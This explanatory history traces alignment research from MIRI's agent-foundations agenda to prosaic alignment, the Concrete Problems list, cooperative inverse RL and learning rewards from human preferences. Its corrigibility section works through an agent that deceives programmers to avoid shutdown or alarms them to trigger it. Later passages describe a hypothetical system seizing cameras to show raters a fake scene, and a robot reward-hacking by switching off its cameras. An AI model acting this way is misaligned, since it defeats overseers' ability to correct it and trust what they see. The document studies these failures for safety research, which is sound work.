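# When alignment research turned to machine learning: deep reinforcement learning, GPT-3 or ChatGPT

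## What did alignment researchers work on before machine learning became their main material?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of it is now experimental. Researchers test how a trained model behaves, change its training, and look inside it to see what the training did. But through the 2000s and into the mid-2010s, the few people who worked on alignment full-time mostly did mathematics and philosophy about idealised agents. They sought a mathematical or conceptual account of agents and goals before working on any particular AI system, an approach that can be called theory-first research.

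There are three candidate dates for when alignment research turned to machine learning. In 2016 and 2017, researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems in machine learning, and trained game-playing agents from human judgements of their behaviour. In 2020, the company OpenAI released GPT-3, a program that writes text, and in 2022 it released a successor, ChatGPT, to the public. An early date would mean that alignment researchers made the change before the products arrived rather than after. Whichever date is right, understanding the change requires knowing what they worked on before.

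### The agenda of 2014

The mathematician I. J. Good had already expressed the worry behind theory-first research in 1965, when he imagined a machine clever enough to design better machines than itself. He wrote that it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it told people how to keep it under control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the step from speculation to formal work to the 2000s, when writers began to model a future AI as a rational agent. Such an agent assigns every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Most of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded under another name in 2000, and at Oxford's Future of Humanity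 Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005.

MIRI set out its programme on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI later retitled it and collected it with a supporting paper on each problem as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" became the name for the whole line of work.

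Several of its problems concern reasoning, including logical uncertainty. In one example, a box contains a complicated contraption that sends a ball out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe the uncertainty of someone who does not know which contraption is in the box, but not that of someone who knows exactly which contraption it is and still cannot work out where the ball will go. The theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does.

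A related difficulty arises in decision theory, because to choose well an agent must compare what would happen under each action, including those it will not take. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, even though the copy is bound to make the same move. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that accounts for such logical links and also covers near-copies, such as an opponent that matches the agent 98% of the time.

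Another problem was how an agent could trust its successors. An agent that improves itself or builds something smarter must trust the result without being able to predict its actions in detail, since a successor it could fully predict would not be smarter. In formal logic, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the natural argument for trust, which is that the agent's reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way. The theorem says that a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. The agenda also included the problem of world models, or how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself.

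The remaining two problems are corrigibility and value learning. A corrigible system cooperates with its own correction, letting its programmers switch it off or change its goals. Value learning is the problem of getting a system to acquire human goals that nobody can write down in full. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a training set that labels scenes of happy humans as good. The simplest rule that fits the labels might favour human-shaped dolls that imitate happiness.

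### Why theory had to come first

This work deliberately required no computer. Soares and Fallenstein held that testing could never give enough confidence, because a system smarter than its makers may find strategies they never thought to test for. They pointed to a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the evolved designs used tracks on the circuit board as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers. A safety case would therefore need both an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an account of why this particular system solves it. The account has to wait until the system exists, but they argued that work on the problem statement could start at once.

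Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to search the tree of all possible moves and work backwards from the end. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal solution for intelligence in general. They added that nobody could safely delegate finding it to an AI, since a system with a motive to deceive could hardly be asked to design the cure for deception, and that ordinary AI research might never find it.

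The argument relies heavily on the analogy with chess, perhaps too heavily. Chess has complete rules, but nobody had such rules for an agent acting in the world. The oscillator is awkward evidence too, since Bird and Layzell discovered the radio trick by running an experiment. One early reader objected more generally in a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubting that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed. The reader expected the two to evolve together and reported that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

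Soares and Fallenstein wrote that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, it was difficult if not impossible to begin aligning real ones, so they chose problems that would matter whatever the design. That was a good reason to work on theory only as long as nobody had a plausible design. It no longer applied for researchers who came to believe that developers would build advanced AI with known machine-learning techniques, the assumption behind what they called prosaic alignment.

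### An agent with a shutdown button

One problem best illustrates the work. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored by its normal goal if they leave the button alone, and by a separate rule that rewards shutting down if they press it. The problem is how large to make that reward.

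Put in some illustrative numbers. Left running, the agent earns 10. The programmers will press with probability 0.4, and an agent that shuts down on command earns a payoff *c*. The agent can also interfere, at a cost of 1 to its normal work. By deceiving the programmers it can cut the probability of a press to 0.1, and by alarming them it can raise it to 0.7. Its expected utilities are:

- leave the button alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4*c* = 6 + 0.4*c*
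- prevent the press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*
- provoke the press: 0.3 × 9 + 0.7*c* = 2.7 + 0.7*c*

| Payoff for shutting down (*c*) | Leave alone | Prevent | Provoke | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8.1 | 2.7 | Deceives the programmers to stay on |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.7 | Leaves the button alone |
| 20 | 14 | 10.1 | 16.7 | Alarms the programmers to get switched off |

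The agent expects a higher score from preventing shutdown whenever *c* is below 7, and from provoking it whenever *c* is above 11. Survival is not one of the agent's goals, and it resists shutdown at *c* = 0 only because it expects to score more by running. Provoking shutdown may be the worse failure, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might do real harm to make someone else press it.

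A shutdown payoff between 7 and 11 is safe, but that range shrinks to between 9.7 and 10.1 if interference lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1. A more capable agent would presumably lose less by interfering. The right payoff also changes with the agent's prospects. If the agent unexpectedly wins a lottery, it expects far more from staying on, and a payoff that the programmers fixed in advance becomes too low.

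The obvious fix is to let the compensation vary as well. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, and Soares and colleagues examined a version of it. For each action, let *V* be the score the agent expects if nobody presses the button. If somebody presses it, the agent receives a correction that brings its expected score to exactly *V*. If *p* is the probability of a press, the agent's total expected score is (1 − *p*)*V* + *pV*, which equals *V* whatever the value of *p*. In the example above, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and either kind of interference is worth 9, so the agent does not interfere, and the problem appears, so far, to be solved.

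An agent that is compensated for shutdown with the score it would expect if the button weren't pressed still has a reason to control the button. Suppose the agent will earn 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score given no press is 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The compensation on tails is therefore also 10, and the agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 for certain. More generally, it gains by arranging its own shutdown after any bad news, and by disabling anything that would shut it down after good news.

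The second flaw is that the agent has no incentive to build things that obey the shutdown command. For example, it might have to write software for heavy machinery. Software that halts on command gives *V* = 10, and software that ignores the command is slightly more convenient and gives *V* = 10.01. The agent picks the software that ignores the command, because the compensation cancels any penalty the shutdown rule puts on runaway machinery, however severe. Soares and colleagues had five requirements: that the agent shut down on command, neither prevent nor cause the command, build only successors that obey it, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They knew of no utility function that met all five, and they described the problem as wide open.

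*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that the results follow directly from expected-utility maximisation, with no exotic assumptions about agents or buttons. They hold for any system that maximises expected utility, whatever its builders make it from. They establish nothing about other systems, and Burden et al. observe that humans have general intelligence without obviously maximising anything. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) also disputes that both failures are equally grave. It defends systems that aim at their own shutdown, on the view that their incentive to manipulate people is less serious than Soares and colleagues held. The method Soares and colleagues used matters as much to the history of the field as their results. They worked with definitions, theorems and toy cases, and tested a proposal only by looking for a case that breaks it.

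### How dominant was it?

The theory-first programme dominated technical work in what was then a very small field. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts total spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it split roughly equally between MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute worked mainly on broad questions of strategy, so nearly all the technical work was done by MIRI, whose agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning.

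By 2016 spending had reached about $6.6 million across more than 50 organisations. MIRI was still the largest technical research group, with seven research fellows against three or four full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind, and in February 2017 its agenda was still the largest coherent research project. MIRI had grown, but its budget of $1.75 million was only about a quarter of the total, down from about half. These estimates are rough, particularly for companies, and cover only people who said they were working on AI safety, so they exclude, for example, a computer scientist proving that an autopilot obeys its specification.

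Event counts are even weaker evidence. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of the field's history, lists 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 under "foundations and strategy", but that is only six of nine events, and the category includes Oxford's strategic work as well as MIRI's mathematics.

MIRI responded to machine learning with a second agenda (Taylor et al., 2016), which set out eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems. But *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a review for donors, found less change of direction than its author had expected, since most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations.

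### Who else was active by 2015

The field had already begun to widen. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit in Boston, brought 79 people to a conference in Puerto Rico, many of them established AI researchers. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 8,600 people signed the open letter that followed, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research.

The letter was based on *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which *AI Magazine* first printed in 2015. The paper divides technical safety into four areas: verification (whether a system meets its formal specification), validity (whether that specification was the right one), security (protection against tampering) and control (whether people can still fix the system once it is running). An example of a validity failure is a robot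 vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its container and cleans up the same dirt again.

The long-term half of the document includes MIRI's problems and cites its reports, but it also covers other work and does not suggest that theory had to come first. Russell and colleagues wanted to know how concepts a machine has learned carry over to new situations. They also discussed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching them act, and called for experiments on simple systems that seek resources.

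The grants were similarly broad. The institute awarded about $7.1 million to 37 teams. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 of this. Bostrom's new strategy centre received $1.5 million. MIRI received $250,000 for its alignment agenda, and a Cambridge project on self-referential reasoning, close to MIRI's interests, received $36,750. These two grants made up about 4% of the money. Three projects on detecting when learning systems are about to fail, led by Percy Liang, Thomas Dietterich and Fuxin Li, together received twice as much as those two combined. Stuart Russell received $342,727 for value alignment, and Paul Christiano received $50,000 to study systems guided by predictions of what a human overseer would have done.

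Some applicants presented their work as an alternative to theory. In an abstract published by the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a team from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA called formal proof the "prevailing tendency" in work on self-improving systems. The team objected that proofs rest on idealised assumptions about the world, and proposed to test systems as they accumulated experience. Grant applicants have reason to exaggerate the dominance of the approach they want to replace, but the 2014 funding figures support the team's description. The grants supported a variety of work, but not yet a programme of experiments on large neural networks, which were only then becoming capable enough to make such experiments worthwhile.

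### Deep reinforcement learning and language models

Alignment researchers later turned to two kinds of machine learning. Both use neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, instead of a programmer setting them by hand, by repeatedly making small changes that improve a score.

In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), the network chooses actions. It takes in an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and gives a probability for each available move. This mapping from observations to actions is the policy. After each move, the environment returns a reward, a number such as the points just won. At first the policy is close to random. Training runs the game many times and adjusts the weights so that moves that led to more reward than usual become more likely. The programmer specifies what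 counts as winning but not how to play. This creates the same problem as with the vacuum cleaner, because the policy learns to earn the reward as written, whether or not that matches what the programmer intended.

A deep RL agent closely resembles the agents in MIRI's papers because it acts in an environment and training pushes it towards a high score, but nobody writes its utility function. Any goals it has are somewhere in its weights, and researchers have to run it to find out what it will do.

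A language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, it does this across an enormous body of writing, and each error adjusts the network's weights. Predicting text well requires more than grammar. Continuing "the capital of France is" requires a fact, and the ability to add helps with continuing a worked sum.

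Developers can then adapt the model by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through a second, much shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour they want. In prompting, the user describes or demonstrates the task in the input text, without changing the weights. The prompt might be an instruction or a few English sentences each followed by its French translation, and the model continues the pattern. Burden et al. explain that earlier language models each did one job, whereas a single pretrained model can do many.

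In 2016 the impressive results came from deep RL. Networks had reached human level on most of a set of Atari video games, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined deep RL with search, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March. Language models of the time helped with narrow tasks such as translation but wrote little that could pass for human writing. By 2020 a deep RL system had beaten the world champions at Dota 2, a complex team video game, but could do nothing else. GPT-3, with suitable prompts, could answer questions, summarise documents, add small numbers and write passable essays and poems.

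By 2022 language models could write working code from plain descriptions, and ChatGPT could hold a conversation on almost any subject. Reinforcement learning had become one of the steps in training these models. They still reasoned inconsistently and stated falsehoods with confidence. In a chapter published in 2023, Burden et al. judged them "generally not that useful for assisting with practical tasks", but that judgment was soon outdated.

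## What is prosaic alignment, and what would show that it had displaced theory-first work?

Deep RL had given alignment researchers a plausible guess about how developers might build advanced AI, and on 19 November 2016 Paul Christiano published a blog post arguing that they should act on it. Christiano was finishing a doctorate in learning theory at Berkeley and had already written about agent foundations. He used the term "prosaic AI" for a system that can do what humans do and that developers could build by combining known techniques with enough computing power and data, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Prosaic alignment is research on making such a system do what people intend.

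### Christiano's argument

Christiano's argument starts from his estimate that there was a better than 10% chance that developers would build prosaic AI. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and thirty years of research suggested that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with programs that depend on understanding how to think.

Christiano's next premise was that nobody would know how to align the resulting system. He expected developers to train it by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate. Profit is such a reward, so he imagined an autonomous company that learns to maximise it. The company might sell cheaper widgets, but it might also manipulate its rivals and influence governments, and its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its hardware and its reward signal. Researchers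 had ideas for aligning such a system, but nobody could have turned them into working code. An agreement to keep these systems weak would be fragile, because anyone who cheated would gain an advantage.

Building the system would not supply the missing idea either. Christiano granted that having it might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. But he argued that most of what they would learn, such as the best network architecture or training tricks, hardly affected the existing proposals for alignment, so the problem was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would ever be.

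Christiano concluded that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He had two reasons besides the one-in-ten chance that advanced AI would be prosaic. First, whatever developers build will probably share many techniques with prosaic AI, so the work would be useful even if advanced AI turned out not to be prosaic. Second, prosaic AI is most likely in futures where advanced AI arrives early, before many people have worked on alignment. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth about ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. If, to simplify, prosaic AI comes early and anything else comes late, the prosaic case has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1, slightly more than the 0.9 for everything else. The conclusion depends heavily on that factor of ten, which Christiano based on a simple rule of thumb about diminishing returns.

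### Two objections

Some people held that nobody can do useful work on alignment before knowing what powerful AI will look like. Soares and Fallenstein had accepted a version of this, so they chose problems that did not depend on how the AI was designed. Christiano answered that if prosaic AI is plausible, researchers may already know roughly what powerful AI will look like. He added that if they can make no progress now, they will be in trouble when it arrives.

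He also put a limit on what researchers could gain by waiting. Suppose there are four equally likely designs and each needs its own alignment method. Researchers who pick one today have a one-in-four chance of working on the right one, so waiting until they know which it is makes each hour of work at most four times as productive. In general, productivity rises by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design. This limit is reassuring only if researchers can already describe a fairly likely design. If most of the probability lies on designs that nobody has thought of, *p* may be tiny and the gain from waiting could be large.

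*What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by a former OpenAI researcher, links the same objection to a later argument that larger language models should be built so that safety researchers would have realistic systems to study. The fear of working without such systems led some people to develop theory that would apply to any design, and others to help build the systems.

MIRI's researchers objected on different grounds. They thought that aligning a prosaic system was probably infeasible, and that safety depended on understanding intelligence far better before anyone built one. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because it requires ruling out every possible method, and that nobody had an argument nearly that strong. He added that if MIRI was right, the world needed to know, because developers could not then count on solving alignment after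 building a system. Strong evidence of this might persuade them to coordinate or change their approach.

Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, doubted that research would produce such evidence. He argued that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible programs, so nobody is likely to find a fundamental reason why they cannot be built. He thought it more likely that they take longer to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons. This weakens Christiano's reply, since years of failure might leave everyone as uncertain as before.

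### Messy and principled AI

Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's machine-learning agenda, described the dispute at the time as one between messy and principled AI. A messy system comes from a search, such as the repeated adjustment of a network's weights, and its makers need not understand how it reasons. A principled system follows a theory of reasoning that its makers understand, as a chess program follows Shannon's search. Both sides expected highly advanced systems to seek resources and deceive their operators by default, and thought that patching individual failures would not fix the underlying problem.

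MIRI's best reason for putting theory first was that training a network can hide a problem without solving it. A network that learns to predict which mathematical statements are true must deal with logical uncertainty somehow, but its makers do not find out how, so they cannot explain why it should behave well on a new kind of problem. This matters most for tasks whose results nobody can easily check. A search can find a system that does well on small, checkable tasks but may pursue something else when given a large one.

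Soares also worried about small mistakes made early. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

Christiano's best argument was that an aligned system that ignored the most effective techniques would probably be weaker than its rivals, because safety researchers are a small fraction of AI researchers and are unlikely to out-invent the rest. He wanted a way to turn whatever technique works into an equally capable aligned version. He doubted that all of MIRI's problems needed solving, since people manage without a finished decision theory, and good reasoning, like biology, may be too messy for a compact theory. He also did not think a system needed a perfect model of human wishes. Even a crude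 model would show that people do not want the system to kill them, and that it should ask them what to do.

Taylor found both sets of reasons at least somewhat compelling. She leaned towards Christiano's approach but thought the problem of uncheckable tasks called for agent-foundations work, and Christiano mostly agreed with her about that problem. In the discussion that followed, participants came to doubt that "messy" versus "principled" was the right division. One suggested that the real question was whether safety researchers should make aligned versions of other people's algorithms or invent their own.

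The disagreement lasted. In an interview with Bergal (2019) for AI Impacts, Christiano said that no good evidence justified confident pessimism about AI. In 2021 he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he saw roughly even odds of finding an algorithm that aligns something like deep learning and stays competitive with it. He described MIRI as very pessimistic about aligning anything that resembled deep learning. He said its researchers hoped at most to have such a system do one important task, at great expense, and to use that to make the world safer.

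*What just happened?* concludes that the bet on known techniques was right, because developers have come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. That supports the first step of Christiano's argument, but it does not show that anyone can align the resulting systems. Its author also thinks both sides missed the possibility that researchers might use a theory of intelligence to align a neural network built without one.

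### Theory about machine learning

Someone could accept Christiano's whole argument and never run an experiment. In 2016 he thought researchers needed some good ideas before they would know which experiments to run, and much of his early work consisted of proposals on paper. He later described his method in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a training algorithm, then tries to invent a plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives its makers and resists correction. If he succeeds, he looks for a better algorithm.

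One of Christiano's examples starts with a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses the plan whose video they would rate highest. The system fails when it has a more accurate model of the world than the raters do and finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and makes them show a pleasant fake scene, which the raters prefer to any real future. Christiano did not know whether this would ever happen, but he kept looking because it was plausible.

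Soares and colleagues had tested their shutdown proposals in much the same way, but they were testing utility functions for an idealised agent. Christiano was testing ways to train neural networks, which is why his theory counts as prosaic and theirs as theory-first. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He did not expect theory to be enough, and thought practical work would probably outweigh it by orders of magnitude in the end. He wanted the two to proceed in parallel.

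In May 2016, six months before Christiano's post, MIRI (2016) assigned half its team to the same question, what would follow if techniques like those of present-day machine learning led to human-level AI. MIRI did not share Christiano's optimism, and most of the work it planned was theoretical. One problem concerned an image classifier whose training pictures show tanks only on cloudy days and other scenes only on sunny ones. Given a picture of a tank in sunshine, the classifier should detect that its training does not settle the answer and ask a person. MIRI wanted realistic statistical limits on how often such a system would make mistakes or need to ask. Researchers can work on that without running experiments, even though the problem is entirely about machine learning. The turn to machine learning therefore has an earlier date if it is identified by the prosaic assumption rather than by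 experiments.

### Two changes under one name

The "turn to machine learning" can mean either that alignment researchers moved from theory-first work to research based on machine learning, or that they went from mainly studying deep RL agents to mainly studying language models. Dating the first change to 2016 is therefore consistent with dating the second to 2020.

For several years, the shift to experimental work was under way while the shift to language models had barely begun. *What just happened?* places a partial move towards practical and experimental work around the time of OpenAI's founding (December 2015). Yet reinforcement learning was still the dominant approach in 2019, according to *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. Leading researchers were debating that year whether AI could ever understand human values. *What just happened?* recalls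 that even the few people at DeepMind who worked on language in 2018 and 2019 did so mostly in game-like worlds, where they trained virtual characters to follow written instructions.

### What a date depends on

Even for the first change alone, the date depends on whose work one counts. Forum writers could take up a new argument within weeks. Company teams first had to hire people and secure computing power, but they could then work on machine learning from the start. Many conference authors had never done theory-first work, so a surge in their alignment papers would show that new researchers had joined the field, but would give little evidence of whether any theorist had changed approach.

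The answer also depends on what one accepts as a sign of change. A stated programme is the earliest sign and probably the least reliable. After MIRI decided to divide its team, for example, its publications stayed mostly on agent foundations. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which presented the finished machine-learning agenda that July, also promised a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty, so the older programme was still productive.

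A working method that other people copy is better evidence than a plan they endorse, because copying takes more effort. But years may pass before anyone copies a method, so the shift could be dated from the method's invention or from its spread. The date when most papers became prosaic depends on which papers count as alignment research, so it is less exact than it sounds, and papers appear some time after the work. Jobs and funding usually change before papers do, but they can also mislead, since a company may pay for "alignment" work because it improves a product. *What just happened?* argues that the leading AI companies did this.

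Then there is the threshold, or how much change is enough. The figures below describe an invented field.

| Year | Theory-first papers | Papers on deep RL agents | Papers on language models | Machine-learning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 20 | 11 | 1 | 38% |
| 4 | 22 | 27 | 6 | 60% |
| 5 | 24 | 42 | 30 | 75% |
| 6 | 20 | 50 | 130 | 90% |

Suppose the largest theory group announces in year 2 that it will put half its time into machine learning. Machine-learning papers become the majority in year 4, and the number of theory-first papers first falls in year 6. Any of these years could reasonably date the first change, and people can choose different ones while agreeing on every figure in the table. The date also depends on whose papers are counted. If one company team wrote eight of the papers in year 3, seven of them on machine learning,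 that team had a machine-learning majority a year before the field did. The second change comes in year 6 if it is dated by when papers on language models overtake papers on agents.

The word "displaced" fits the last of the three dates, ChatGPT, best. Between years 1 and 5, theory-first research grew from 18 papers to 24 while its share fell from 90% to 25%, so newcomers had outnumbered the theorists without replacing them. Even the drop in year 6 could have causes other than displacement. It would be evidence of displacement if theorists had switched to machine learning, or if people who would once have joined them were now going elsewhere.

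## How much had changed by the end of 2017?

The case for the earliest date begins with a list of safety problems that six researchers considered ready for experiments. They published it in June 2016, five months before Christiano's post on prosaic alignment. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of the subject "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog.

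### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. It sorts accidents by the step at which the design went wrong and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designers may have chosen the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else in the building that the robot should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues call this problem negative side effects. In reward hacking, the robot earns the reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can switch off its cameras.

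Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system well when its designers can recognise good work but can't check it often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object it finds.

The last two problems arise while the robot is learning, even if its objective is right. Safe exploration means trying new things without causing a disaster. The robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions the robot trains in and those it works in. Habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and the robot may not recognize that its training hasn't prepared it for the new setting.

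Most of these worries were older than the paper. Reward hacking, for example, generalises what theorists called wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. Amodei and colleagues also cite the evolved circuit that turned into a radio, which Soares and Fallenstein had used to argue that testing could never give enough confidence. Amodei and colleagues treated the circuit as one case of a general failure that researchers should provoke and study. They observed that work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical, and proposed training agents in worlds with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions, to find out which learning methods keep the agent working on the real task.

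They suggested similar experiments for the other problems. To study side effects, researchers could have an agent move a block through a room full of vases, rearrange the vases every time, and leave them out of the reward. The agent would need some general reluctance to disturb things, which is hard to define. If the designers penalise every change from the starting state, the agent will also try to stop people from changing anything. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is harmful if the agent is carrying a heavy box. For oversight, they suggested showing an agent its reward on only a random tenth of its attempts, and then teaching one to play Atari games when it can ask for the score only a handful of times.

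The paper reported no experiments of its own, so it is evidence only of a research programme. Karnofsky (2016), in an Open Philanthropy post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it as an example of the research the organisation most wanted to fund. He also disclosed that four of the six authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, so his praise should carry somewhat less weight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still takes the paper's list of five problems as a standard classification, and compares three of them with real cases to find what the definitions leave out.

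### A game between a human and a robot

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley published its own approach in the same month. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which measures what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" aimed to fix two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that infers a person's goals by watching them might adopt those goals as its own, and start wanting coffee for itself in the morning. The method also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. The paper instead proposed a game in which the robot's goal is always to serve the human, so both benefit when the human teaches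 and the robot learns.

In one of their examples, the human values a paperclip at *θ* and a staple at 1 − *θ*, and the robot knows only that *θ* lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If *θ* is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot then infers only that *θ* is below 0.5, takes the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

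Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of strategies is exponentially easier to find in their game than in cooperative games of this type generally, because only the human's preference is hidden from the robot. They then ran a small experiment in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid for a while and the robot had to continue alone. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that just collected the most reward. A teaching demonstration might visit both valuable areas on the map, whereas an expert would go straight to the better one and stay.

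The theory assumes that the human and robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted was infeasible in reality. Solutions were also hard to compute because their method in effect chooses a complete plan of what the human would do under every possible preference. With 3 actions and 10 possible preferences, there are already 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such plans. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed that exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

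This work doesn't belong clearly to either side of this history. It began with a formal account of goals, as MIRI's papers did, and its experiment was minor. But it grew out of an established branch of machine learning and appeared at one of that field's main conferences. It shows that by mid-2016 a researcher could do mathematics about alignment inside machine learning, so not every theorem from these years should be counted as resistance to the change.

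### Learning a reward from comparisons

A year later, in June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that worked on the deep RL systems of the day. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from the difficulty of writing a reward for a task such as scrambling an egg. A person can't easily write a formula that uses a robot's sensor readings to measure how well an egg is scrambled, and may not be able to demonstrate the movement if the robot has an unusual body. But people can often recognise good behaviour.

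They could not have a person score everything the agent did, because deep RL needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and let the agent learn from those predictions. Amodei and colleagues had listed this idea among their approaches to scalable oversight.

The person sees two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call a tie, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair is discarded. The reward model gives every moment in a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total for the clip. If clip A has the total *a* and clip B has the total *b*, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers A is

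P(A preferred) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

where exp(*a*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same idea, since the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other.

Suppose the moments in clip A have predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and those in clip B have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer. The reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output before the agent used it.

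Training the reward model means reducing its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the person's choices. For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

| Lead of clip A over clip B | Predicted chance that the person prefers A | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
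| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

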